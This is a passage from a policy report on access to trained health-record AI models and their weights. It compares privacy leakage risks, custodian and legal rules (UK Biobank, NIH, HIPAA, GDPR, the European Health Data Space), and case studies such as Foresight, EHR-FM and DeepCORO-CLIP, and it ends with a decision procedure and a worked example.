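|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers move the model to other records | The developers | The developers or their funders | Use of the outside records | Yes, by not publishing |
| Hospitals borrow the weights | The hospital, within the agreement | Mostly the hospital | The agreement and the hospital's ethics review | Only if the agreement allows it |
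| The tester enters the secure environment | The tester, within an approved project | The operator, which may charge the tester | The project and every export | Usually not, if the custodian controls access |
| The custodian runs the test code | The tester, but the custodian can refuse | Mostly the custodian | The code and the output | Only if the terms allow it |
| An independent body uses hidden data | The body | The developer, a public funder or a charity | Access to the model | Often, if it commissioned the test |
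| Developers publish a repeatable run | The developers first, then anyone with the data | Each team pays for its own run | A data use agreement (DUA) | Its own results, but not those of other teams |

Approval times are hard to compare because few custodians publish them. Obermeyer told Congress that getting any US federal health data takes months or years. Assembling the data for Obermeyer's own research on sudden cardiac death took ten years, and the research eventually used Swedish records because access there was quicker. Tests that need several approvals can take longer if each body waits for the previous one to decide.

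### Errors that only the weights reveal

A tester who can send unlimited queries and see exact probabilities can find many of a model's errors, including poor predictions for a particular group. Access to the weights is most useful for finding faults in the model file and faults that appear when somebody alters the model.

A tester who sees only a model's predictions might never notice that the model file contains training records, as a support vector machine's does. The tester might also miss an unwanted pattern that barely affects current predictions but causes trouble after a hospital retrains the model for another task. Researchers who have the weights can examine how the model represents each disease. Shmatko and colleagues did this with Delphi-2M and found that some diseases clustered by the source of the record instead of by medical similarity.

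Rare failures are another reason to examine the weights. Delphi-2M covers 1,256 diseases, which can form about 788,000 pairs and 329 million groups of three. A hosted interface is unlikely to allow a query for each, and a dangerous prediction might occur for only one of them. Someone with the weights can test far more combinations and calculate which changes to a patient's history would alter a prediction most. This makes the search much more efficient but does not guarantee finding every failure.

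Guo and colleagues needed the weights to test whether further training on local records would improve the model, and it did at both hospitals. A hospital with only a hosted interface could have measured the original model's accuracy but could not have trained it further.

Even with the weights, a checker needs the health records to find other errors, such as wrong diagnoses in the training labels or patients who appear in both the training and test groups.

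### Terms that protect checking

Most access agreements, including Stanford's, mainly restrict the user. To protect independent checking, an agreement also has to bind the developer. Some of the following terms have precedents, but others are only proposals.

| Term | What the agreement could require | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The tester may publish any result, good or bad, after a short check for patient data and trade secrets | UK Biobank requires its researchers to publish; a US rule protects some public criticism of certified health software |
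| Frozen version | The developer keeps the tested version unchanged and available until the study and any dispute are over | Researchers freeze weights during studies, as in the Danish test; a contractual duty is a proposal |
| Response deadline | The developer answers access requests and draft papers within 30 days, and silence counts as consent to publication | The developers of the thyroid ultrasound models promise to answer requests within a week; a binding deadline is a proposal |
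| Archived weights | The developer deposits each published or sold version with a custodian for ten years | A proposal |

A right to publish gives researchers little protection unless the agreement sets a deadline for the developer's review. Without one, the developer could review a critical paper for years and never formally refuse it. The agreement should also name someone other than the developer to decide what counts as a trade secret, because the developer could otherwise classify the model's error rate as one.

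The developer can show that a version is frozen by publishing a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a weight. Users of a hosted model cannot calculate the fingerprint, but they can send the model the same invented patient records before and after the study and check that the answers match. If each hospital trains the model locally, as with the second version of Epic's sepsis model, each would have to keep its own frozen copy.

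Archived weights would let scientists investigate a model after its developer had replaced it or gone out of business. Keeping them could conflict with patients' right to withdraw, since an old version retains what it learned from the records of patients who have since withdrawn. A custodian could reduce the conflict by storing the archive in a secure research environment and opening it only to investigate a disputed result or harm to a patient. The custodian would still have to tell patients, before they gave their records, that withdrawing would not remove the records' influence from the archived copy.

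## Who has the authority to allow or forbid release?

Developers can promise outsiders a frozen or archived copy of a model only if they have the right to share it, and often they don't. The custodian that supplied the records usually sets conditions on anything computed from them. A research funder may add its own, and privacy law applies regardless of any contract. An open release must comply with all of these, so the custodian's approval is not enough if the release would break the law or the funder's conditions.

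### What custodians allow

Researchers who train a model on UK Biobank's records own the model and its weights. Under UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, they must return the weights to UK Biobank, which can pass them on to other approved researchers. They may also share the trained model with anyone else on terms they choose, unless a user could retrieve all or part of a participant's data from it, generate equivalent data (real or synthetic), or otherwise use it as a substitute for the records. UK Biobank treats sharing such a model as sharing the records themselves.

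Delphi-2M would probably fail this test because it can generate artificial life histories. Those histories showed no sign of copying, but the rule covers synthetic data as well as copies. A model that only estimates the risk of one disease would be more likely to pass. It might pass even if an attacker could tell who was in its training data, because the rule does not mention membership inference. That omission matters most for models trained only on participants with one disease.

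UK Biobank leaves this judgement to the researcher, who may want to publish the model. It has more control over what leaves its online platform. Its *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* allows researchers to download only summary results from the platform. UK Biobank closed the platform after participants' records appeared for sale in April 2026. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced that researchers would at first be unable to download any results when it reopened. UK Biobank planned to start checking a limited number of exports by hand later in 2026, until its automated system was ready. A model trained on the platform therefore has to wait for these checks, even if it passes the test for sharing. Researchers who downloaded records before the platform became the default may still use them for approved projects, and a model trained on those copies does not go through an export check.

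Custodians also depend on the bodies that supply their records. The government bodies that provide data on participants' health had to be satisfied with the platform's security before UK Biobank could reopen it, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* In 2025, NHS England paused Foresight, a model trained on records from across England, because doctors' representatives objected.

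The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) is much stricter and does not let any AI model leave its secure research environment, where it links data from long-running British studies to health and other official records. In December 2025, UK LLC explained that weights might contain information about participants and that the ban applied whatever the type of model or its intended use. Researchers could still ask to bring a model in at that time, but they have not been able to since May 2026. UK LLC expects to relax the import rule eventually.

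The two bans prevent external validation, both of outside models on UK LLC's records and of models trained at UK LLC on other patients' records. Researchers can still train and test models inside UK LLC, but adding AI to an approved project requires fresh ethics approval and a new application.

Statistics Denmark's *Rules for data safety under the microdata scheme* (2022), which predates most of this debate, allows researchers to take out results such as tables and graphs if nobody can recognise an individual in them. Each table cell should normally cover at least three people. Researchers may not take out records about individuals, even without the coded identity numbers, or program code or logs that contain such records.

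These rules are hard to apply to a trained model. A decision tree could meet the three-person minimum if every final branch contained at least three people, but a neural network has no cells to count. Statistics Denmark also expects exported results in a form researchers could readily publish, which describes a table of 20 regression coefficients much better than a file of several million weights.

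PhysioNet, the repository that distributes the MIMIC hospital records, lets approved users download the data. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) warns that the data use agreement forbids them to share the data with third parties, including by sending it to an online AI service that might keep it. It recommends running language models locally. The notice also covers MIMIC's derivatives but does not address releasing model weights. On the MIMIC-IV page, PhysioNet asks researchers to treat derived models as sensitive and to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. However, anyone can download the TorchXRayVision model trained on MIMIC-CXR.

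A simple risk score with 20 coefficients could therefore leave one custodian's environment and not another's, though its privacy risk is the same in both. UK LLC's ban is easy to enforce and needs no staff who can attack models, but it blocks the risk score along with an image generator that copies scans. UK Biobank's test separates the two but relies on the researcher to apply it honestly and competently. A custodian could combine the strengths of both by adopting criteria like UK Biobank's and having its own staff run the leakage tests, as the Health Informatics Centre in Dundee does.

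### The NIH pause on sharing generative models

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, controls access to large collections of human genomic data, some of it linked to health information. Under NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), generative models trained on these data, and the models' weights, count as derivatives of the data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved the use, but may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew an expiring project.

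NIH called this a temporary pause and said the reason was the risk that models memorise and leak data. It asked the public how researchers could share such models safely, in a consultation that closed on 16 July 2025 (NIH, *Comment Form*, 2025). NIH appears not to have issued the guidance it promised, so the pause remains in force.

The duty to delete models may harm reproducibility more than the limit on sharing does. If a team publishes a paper and then closes the project, it has to destroy the model that the paper describes. Another group that later doubts the result can't test the original model, even with NIH approval. An archive of models described in published papers, open only to approved researchers, would address this without a public release, but the pause makes no exception for one.

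The notice names only generative models, although Knolle and colleagues found that classification models also left some patients highly exposed. NIH's older ban on passing on derivatives of its data might also cover a classifier's weights, but the notice leaves that unclear.

*Regulating genome language models* (Sokhansanj and Rosen, 2025) describes a conflict between AI researchers, who generally encourage open release, and the rules for genomic data, which strictly control who may see the data and why. Sokhansanj and Rosen propose certifying models before release, with standards for how much genetic information anyone could extract. They argue that filtering a model's answers is not enough, because people who download the weights can use them without supervision. The proposal is sensible, but certifiers would need a limit on acceptable leakage, and legislators have not provided one. Tonekaboni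 and colleagues note that even the EU's AI Act sets no threshold for memorisation or membership inference.

A draft NIH policy (2025) would extend controlled access to personal health data from all the research NIH supports. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the risk was very low, or if federal law or an international agreement allowed it. A repository that only asked users to register would not count as controlled. The draft has no specific rule for trained models. In its comments on the draft, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled environments.

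The UK government is also influencing custodians' decisions about genomic data through guidance for major holders, which it published in July 2026. According to HRA's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), the government expects these holders to use secure research environments and to control access from abroad.

### HIPAA and evidence of leakage

HIPAA applies to US hospitals, insurers and certain other organisations, and to contractors that handle records for them. Once one of these has properly de-identified a dataset, HIPAA no longer restricts how others use it. A company that trains a model on the dataset may then be bound mainly by its data use agreement (DUA). But HIPAA's two methods of de-identification were designed for records, and evidence that a model leaks its training data could cast doubt on whether either method had adequately de-identified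 the data.

Safe Harbor applies only if the record holder has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that a model could put this condition in doubt if it reproduces patient information or helps someone link records to individuals. They add that the law on this is uncertain.

Under 2012 guidance from the US health department, a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because its staff have read about methods of re-identification. They could know every result in the *Nature* audit and the hospital could still rely on Safe Harbor. Its legal position would be weaker if its own tests showed that its model reproduced a recognisable patient's note, so Safe Harbor gives it a reason to avoid testing.

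Under Expert Determination, the expert assesses the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone, so the result depends partly on who will receive the data. Suppose an expert approves a dataset for ten university teams that have signed a DUA, and one team later wants to publish a model trained on it. The expert considered only those ten supervised teams, but anyone could download the model. The hospital would be safer asking for a new determination that covers the weights and includes test attacks on the finished model.

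Since April 2025, the US Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries including China and Russia. The restriction applies to health data on more than 10,000 people, even if the sender has removed all identifiers. In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot trained on such data can reproduce them when prompted. A company would break the rule by knowingly licensing that chatbot to its parent company in one of those countries. The relevant part of the rule covers sales, licences and similar commercial deals, so it is less clear how it applies to weights that a university publishes for free.

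### When weights are personal data under the GDPR

European developers have to ask whether the weights themselves are personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, answered in its Opinion 28/2024 that this depends on the model. According to the EDPB (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

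- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that give only a probable answer
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

The assessment has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including both normal use of the model and attacks by other people.

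IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that a model counts as anonymous when the developer can demonstrate that these risks are insignificant. A European developer who has never tested the model by attacking it therefore has little evidence to show a regulator. Safe Harbor creates nearly the opposite incentive, because an American hospital may be better off not knowing how large the risks are.

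The EDPB did not define "insignificant" with a number, so developers cannot compare a test score with a legal limit. Suppose an audit of a cancer model trained on 200,000 patients' records finds that attacks do no better than guessing on average, but almost always succeed against 200 of them. The developer might argue that a risk to 0.1% of patients is insignificant, but a regulator could reasonably decide that the model is not anonymous, because the opinion concerns personal data about the individuals in the training set and a successful attack would reveal that a patient had cancer. The developer would have a stronger case if it had trained the model using patient-level differential privacy with a small ε.

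If the weights are personal data, publishing them counts as processing health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other information. The developer needs a legal basis for publication as well as for training. It must also respect patients' rights, including erasure where it applies, but open release makes erasure almost impossible. A hospital that downloads the model may take on duties of its own. Under the opinion, organisations that deploy someone else's model should also check, in proportion to the risk, whether its developer obtained the training data lawfully.

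Whether a model counts as personal data can depend on who receives it. The opinion contrasts a model that only a company's employees can use with one that is open to an unknown number of people, using unknown methods. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in September 2025, in a case about an EU agency that had given the consultancy Deloitte comments labelled with codes instead of names. The court held that such data are not necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case did not concern AI, but by analogy, a model's weights might be anonymous when held by a hospital partner and personal data when posted on a public website, where someone might have both the patients' records and the skill to attack the model.

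In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-based test to the GDPR. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. It would probably help developers who share models with a few partners more than those who release them publicly. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and the EDPB's opinions do not bind the UK regulator.

### Taking a model out under the European Health Data Space

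Under the European Health Data Space Regulation, each member state will have at least one health data access body, which will decide on applications to reuse health records. Researchers with a permit may use the records to train algorithms, but only inside a secure research environment. Under Article 73, the access body must review what they ask to download and let them take out only non-personal data.

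The regulation therefore allows researchers to train a model without guaranteeing that they can take it out of the environment. If the weights count as personal data, they must stay there. An access body will probably have to apply something like the EDPB's two-part test to each model, and its staff will need to run attacks on the model or check attacks that others have run. Researchers must also publish their results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing the work. They could do this with a paper and accuracy figures while the model stays in the environment.

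The regulation came into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on reuse apply only from March 2029, and they will cover genomic data and some other categories only from March 2031. Until these rules apply, the GDPR, national laws and the custodians' own rules govern what researchers may export. Access bodies could use the time to agree on a common leakage test, because without one a model might pass in one country and fail in another.

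### What an NDA changes in law

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) can help a developer argue that nobody is likely to identify a patient from a model. Suppose a French hospital gives a model to one company, which promises to keep it secret, use it only to read scans and let the hospital inspect its security. The company has less opportunity to attack the model than the public would if it were online, and more to lose by doing so. Regulators can consider this when assessing which means of identification are reasonably likely to be used. The hospital still needs technical evidence, because the agreement does not change what an attack would reveal. If the weights leak, the argument largely fails because the agreement does not bind the people who then hold them.

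An NDA cannot waive legal duties. If the weights are personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing them, even if the company has signed an NDA. If they leak, the hospital normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put patients at risk. A clause requiring both sides to keep the leak confidential does not remove that duty.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a data use agreement (DUA) when a hospital shares a "limited data set" for research. This data set may keep dates and postcodes. The recipient must promise, among other things, not to identify or contact patients and to report any use that breaks the agreement. An NDA that protects the hospital's trade secrets but lacks those promises would not be enough.

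Developers also can't use an NDA to get around a custodian's restrictions. If a model fails UK Biobank's test, a researcher may not give it to a company under an NDA, because UK Biobank's agreement forbids sharing it with any third party. NIH has a comparable rule for people who build software and other tools with its controlled data. Its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires an outside partner that needs the data and has no direct federal funding to accept the same terms and get its own approval from NIH. An NDA between the two developers does not replace that approval.

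### The rules side by side

| Custodian or law | What may leave | On what test |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | A trained model, once downloads from the platform allow it | Nobody could use it to retrieve, generate or replace participant-level data |
| UK LLC | No AI model | None; the ban has no exceptions |
| Statistics Denmark | Aggregated results; the 2022 rules do not mention models | Nobody is recognisable, with at least three people in each table cell |
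| PhysioNet, for MIMIC | Data, to approved users; derived models, through PhysioNet | The user has approval and has signed the DUA |
| NIH, for controlled genomic data | Generative models, to approved collaborators, until the project closes | NIH has approved both the use and the recipient |
| HIPAA | De-identified data; it has no separate rule for weights | Safe Harbor: 18 categories of identifier removed and no actual knowledge of a remaining risk. Expert Determination: a very small risk |
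| GDPR | Anonymous weights freely; other weights only with a legal basis and safeguards | An insignificant likelihood of obtaining personal data by extraction or queries |
| European Health Data Space, mostly from March 2029 | Non-personal data, which could include anonymous weights | The health data access body reviews each download |

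## What have developers chosen, and how can the choice be weighed?

Developers often still have some choice after custodians and the law rule out some forms of access. The six models below range from one that must stay inside a government-run computer system to one that anyone can download.

| Model | Patient data | Access to the weights | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life2vec | Health, job and income records from Denmark | Researchers approved under Statistics Denmark's rules | The model could leak personal data | Few outsiders can test it; fake websites used its name |
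| Foresight | NHS records of about 57 million people in England | Approved researchers, inside NHS England's secure environment | Patient privacy | NHS England paused the project in 2025 |
| Med-BERT | Diagnosis codes of about 28 million US patients | The developers have not published them | Unclear; the records came from a commercial database | Other teams must train their own version |
| EHR-FM | Records of 5.77 million people in Taiwan and the US | Promised to researchers who separately obtain the Taiwanese data | Privacy and compliance | US hospitals need a Taiwanese partner |
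| MedGemma 2 | Unclear | Anyone who accepts Google's terms | To help developers build clinical tools | Released in December 2026; earlier versions have been widely adapted |
| DeepCORO-CLIP | Heart X-ray films and reports of 28,117 patients in Montreal | Anyone | To let others use it and build on it | Released in October 2026, so it is too early to tell |

### life2vec and Foresight

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the detail in the life2vec records with an invented man who earned 20,000 kroner in September 2012 as a guard at a castle in Elsinore. Anyone who knew the castle could probably name a real guard from such a record, so removing names gives little protection.

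Membership inference matters much less here because the Danish registers cover everyone living in the country, and the developers used records of people in a limited age range. A positive result would reveal little more than that the person lived in Denmark and was roughly the right age. Extraction could reveal a person's illness, salary and occupation together, so a developer who tested only for membership inference would miss the main risk.

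The life2vec code is public, but researchers can get the weights only under Statistics Denmark's rules. Without access to them, researchers can't check the main result, that life2vec predicted early death about 11% better than the other models Savcisens and colleagues tried.

Foresight had even tighter controls. Researchers at two London universities trained it on more than 10 billion events, such as hospital admissions and vaccinations, to predict what would happen to a patient next. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data and the trained model stay inside the secure environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing but had no access to the data, the model or its output.

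These controls did not prevent a dispute over whether the researchers had permission to use the data. The records included data from family doctors (GPs) that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research. According to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025), a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known that researchers were using this data to train an AI model. The committee asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the data protection regulator. NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer reviewed it, but said that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

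Both sides may be right, because the doctors may have reviewed the wider Covid-19 programme without knowing about this use. In its complaint *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential quotes official minutes that date the GP group's reviews to 2020 and 2021, before Foresight began in 2023. It also cites minutes showing that NHS England ended the approval route Foresight had used. NHS England's independent advisers examined other projects waiting on that route and did not support most of them. This is a critic's account, but others can check the published minutes it cites.

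NHS England's project page describes Foresight as "currently paused", but the page was last edited on 14 July 2025, so work may have resumed since. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) claims that a flagship project's own preprint, apparently Foresight's, contains no evidence of success. Scientists without access to the secure environment cannot test for themselves whether the model works.

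### EHR-FM and Med-BERT

The developers of EHR-FM, the population-health model mentioned earlier, trained it on records of more than 3 million people in Taiwan and 2 million in the US. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* explains that foreign institutions can apply for the Taiwanese data or the model's weights only through a formal collaboration with a research organisation in Taiwan.

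This arrangement makes sense for the Taiwanese patients, because the recipients are already allowed to study their original records. It suits the American patients less well, because the model also learned from their records, which approval to use Taiwan's data does not cover.

The developers call the risk of re-identification "negligible" because the records contain no direct identifiers and only broad personal details such as age and sex. But the average patient has about 259 visits in the dataset, and a history that long is probably unique. If the risk were negligible, privacy would be a weak reason to restrict the weights, and the custodian's rules would be a better one.

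For researchers who already have the Taiwanese data, the weights mainly save the computing needed to train the model. The one-billion-parameter version took about 1,280 hours of processor time, or under $4,000 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The restriction hurts a small US hospital more, because it would need a partner in Taiwan to obtain EHR-FM. The model beat Stanford's CLMBR-T-base in nearly all comparisons where the two had only a few local examples to learn from.

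Med-BERT raises the same problem, and outsiders have no way to get its weights. Laila Rasmy and colleagues reported in 2021 that a disease predictor built on Med-BERT could be as accurate as one trained on ten times as many local examples. Hospitals with few cases would benefit most, but they are the least able to rebuild a model trained on the records of 28 million patients.

### The open releases

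DeepCORO-CLIP's developers released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use. They trained the model on X-ray films taken at the Montreal Heart Institute between 2017 and 2024. An ethics board waived patient consent because the data were de-identified. If a membership test correctly identified a person's films as training data, it would reveal that the person had their heart arteries examined there, usually because a doctor suspected disease.

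*A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* describes a model that converts films into embeddings. The similarity between embeddings distinguished films of the same patient from films of different patients with an AUC of 0.76, although the developers had not trained the model to recognise people. Shared disease or equipment may explain part of this, and the result does not show that anyone can extract a film or identify a member. But it suggests that someone could use the model to help match two sets of unnamed films, so custodians should not assume its embeddings are anonymous.

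Open release lets other hospitals deal with a known weakness of the model. In a blinded test, cardiologists judged 76% of its reports clinically usable, compared with 88% of doctors' reports. The model's most important fault was reporting severe narrowings as absent. Hospitals can lower the threshold at which it flags a narrowing, which recovers most of the missed ones but roughly halves the share of flags that are correct. The developers had tested the model at only one outside centre, so other hospitals need to find the threshold that suits their own patients, which they can do without asking anyone for access.

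Google released MedGemma 2, a general medical model, on 3 December 2026. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) presents it as an open model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices. Users must accept Google's terms and a policy on prohibited uses, according to *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026). Google probably doesn't vet users, since it processes requests for an earlier version immediately, according to that version's *MedGemma model card*. Google also cannot monitor how someone uses a copy on an offline phone.

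MedGemma 2 may not have learned from real patients' medical histories. Hughes (2026), in *Google deepens clinical AI push with new open model for developers*, describes it as trained to parse electronic health records, but a model can learn to do that from artificial records. Faisal describes the training material only as "an expanded body of clinical knowledge". Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* is more specific about the first version, listing de-identified chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images among its training data. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) also lists medical exam questions and 200,000 synthetic text examples. DeepCORO-CLIP is therefore a clearer precedent for openly releasing a model trained on patient data, though it did not learn from full medical histories.

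Access to the six models seems to have depended more on who controlled the records than on what could be learned from knowing that a person was in the training data. Foresight is not allowed to leave its secure environment, even though being in its training data reveals almost nothing about a person in England. Anyone can download the weights of DeepCORO-CLIP, whose training data includes only people who had a heart examination. Six selected cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that developers and custodians do not always match the restriction to the risk.

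### Why NDAs are hard to assess

No non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is documented in any of these six cases. Access to EHR-FM's weights depends on a data licence, Foresight operated under a data sharing agreement, and MedGemma 2 has public terms of use. The Roche-funded pathology study described earlier does not mention an NDA either.

There are few public examples of a developer sharing a health-record model under a named NDA, but the practice may still be common, because companies usually keep these contracts private. Without revealing how the model works, developers could disclose how many partners they have, whether those partners may publish test results, and whether the contract forbids attacks on patients' privacy.

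### A decision procedure

A developer and custodian can work through seven questions before deciding on access.

1. What would membership disclose? It may be only that someone lives in a certain country, or it may be a diagnosis.
2. How exposed are the most exposed patients? The developer should attack its own model and score every patient. If 1 patient in 10,000 is highly exposed, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.
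3. What else could people do with the model that they cannot already do? The answer is the model's marginal risk.
4. What do the custodian, the ethics committee and the law allow? This includes permission to train the model, which the developer should settle before starting.
5. Which studies would become possible with access? The developer should name them, such as tests at other hospitals or adaptation for a rare disease.
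6. What is the least restrictive form of access that deals with the risks found? The developer should be able to link each restriction to a particular risk.
7. When will someone review the decision? The developer should set a date and decide in advance what happens if nobody acts by then.

The second question can be expensive to answer. The *Nature* audit trained 200 models on half of the patients each. If halving the data also halves the training time, doing the same for Delphi-2M would take about 100 processor hours and cost $300 at $3 an hour. The smallest version of EHR-FM with a reported training time would take 1,600 hours and cost $4,800, and the one-billion-parameter version would take 128,000 hours and cost $384,000. Auditing only the small version would save money but could understate the risk, because larger models tend to expose more patients.

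### A worked example

Suppose a group of general hospitals trains a model on the records of 400,000 patients to predict complications after surgery. If 1 patient in 10,000 is highly exposed, that is 40 people, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 400. Knolle and colleagues found both rates among their models trained on skin photographs.

The custodian allows four options: open release, a data use agreement (DUA) with 50 research teams, an NDA with three partners, and open release of a version trained with differential privacy. The comparison below covers ten years and rests on these assumptions, of which the first three are invented:

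- 200 teams would use an openly released model.
- If the weights are public, someone attacks 1% of the highly exposed patients, and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds.
- Each team or partner has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in any year, as in the earlier example. A leak counts as if it happened on the first day, which overstates the harm.
- The private version has a patient-level ε of 1 and a negligible δ, so an attack with a 1% false-positive rate detects at most 2.7% of members.

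| Option | Teams with the model | Chance that the weights become public | Patients found, if 40 are highly exposed | Patients found, if 400 are highly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 200 | 100% | 0.4 | 4 |
| DUA | 50 | 39% | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| NDA | 3 | 3% | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Open release, private version | 200 | 100% | At most 0.01 | At most 0.11 |

"Patients found" is the average number of highly exposed patients whom attackers would correctly identify as members. It leaves out attacks by approved users and partners, so the DUA and NDA figures are somewhat too low.

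Choosing open release instead of the DUA gives 150 more teams the model. If 400 patients are highly exposed, it also leads to about 2.4 more patients being identified, or one for every 62 extra teams. If 40 are highly exposed, one more patient is identified for every 620 extra teams. Identifying a patient would reveal that they had surgery at one of the hospitals, which is private but does not disclose a specific illness. Open release is therefore defensible if 40 patients are highly exposed, but much harder to defend if 400 are.

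The private version looks best on these figures, because it protects patients about as well as the NDA and reaches as many teams as open release. But the developers would first have to show that it still predicts rare complications. They should also use the private version in their own hospitals and report its accuracy in their paper. Otherwise, outsiders would be testing a different model from the one that affects patients.

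If the private version is not accurate enough and 400 patients are highly exposed, a data use agreement is a reasonable start. With 50 teams, the chance of a leak within two years is about 10%, so the developers could schedule a review at two years. By then they would know how many teams had used the model and whether anyone had found a better attack. The nondisclosure agreement would suit a confidential product trial. It would do little to support a scientific claim, because only three partners could check the model and they might not be free to publish their findings.

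#### What would change the answer

The type of patient matters most. If the 400,000 people came from a cancer register, an attack that identified someone in the training data would also reveal that they had had cancer. Open release of the ordinary model would then be hard to justify, even if only 40 patients were highly exposed. The developers could release a private version, or keep the original in a secure research environment and let outsiders test it there.

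The 1% chance of attack is the least certain figure, because there are no documented attacks outside research to base it on. If the true figure were 0.01%, attackers would find an average of 0.04 patients in ten years under open release, even with 400 highly exposed. The DUA would then protect hardly anyone and still exclude 150 teams. If the chance were 50%, attackers would find an average of 200 patients.

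The best choice can also depend on how many people hold the weights. With 500 teams under a DUA, the chance of a leak within ten years would be over 99%, so the agreement would give almost no protection from outsiders. A developer who expects that much demand should consider a hosted interface or a private version instead.

### The case for openness

Faulty models can harm patients, and outsiders find faults more easily when they have access. The Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model came three years after the model's release, although it required only a working copy, not public weights. Privacy attacks on released health models are so far known only from research. Restricting a model to prevent such attacks may therefore leave patients exposed to its faults for longer.

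Open release also helps people access committees tend to exclude. Faisal reports that Jacaranda Health has adapted MedGemma for a maternal-health text service in Tanzania, and that a New Delhi hospital is adapting it to help sort outpatients by urgency.

Open weights can protect privacy, because a hospital can run the model on its own computers instead of sending patients' records to a host. Open-weight models need not perform worse than closed ones. Alkaeed and colleagues compared three open-weight models with a closed one from OpenAI on prescriptions for 100 invented patients. The open-weight models scored 0.81 to 0.85 for overall suitability and the closed model scored 0.78, a difference that could be due to chance.

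### The case for restriction

Patients bear the privacy risk, but they usually do not decide whether to release the model. DeepCORO-CLIP's developers did not need patients' consent even to use their records. The most exposed patients often have unusual conditions and may have the most to lose if others learn about those conditions. A developer can release a restricted model later, but cannot take back a released one if attacks improve. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety, because attackers can work in private and victims may never find out.

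Restricting access may also protect future research by preserving patients' trust. In RCGP (2025), a statement from the GPs' professional body, chair Kamila Hawthorne warned that progress in AI would suffer if patients could not trust how others used their data. If many patients withheld their records, future models would learn from a less representative group. But restricting the weights is not enough to earn that trust, since the Foresight dispute arose even though the model had never left its secure environment.

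The case for restriction is much weaker if independent scientists cannot get access in practice. A developer can test its access process by asking whether a team that expects to find a fault could obtain the model within a few months and publish the result without the developer's permission. If so, restriction does relatively little harm to science. Otherwise, the developer should fix the process or find a version that is safe to release.
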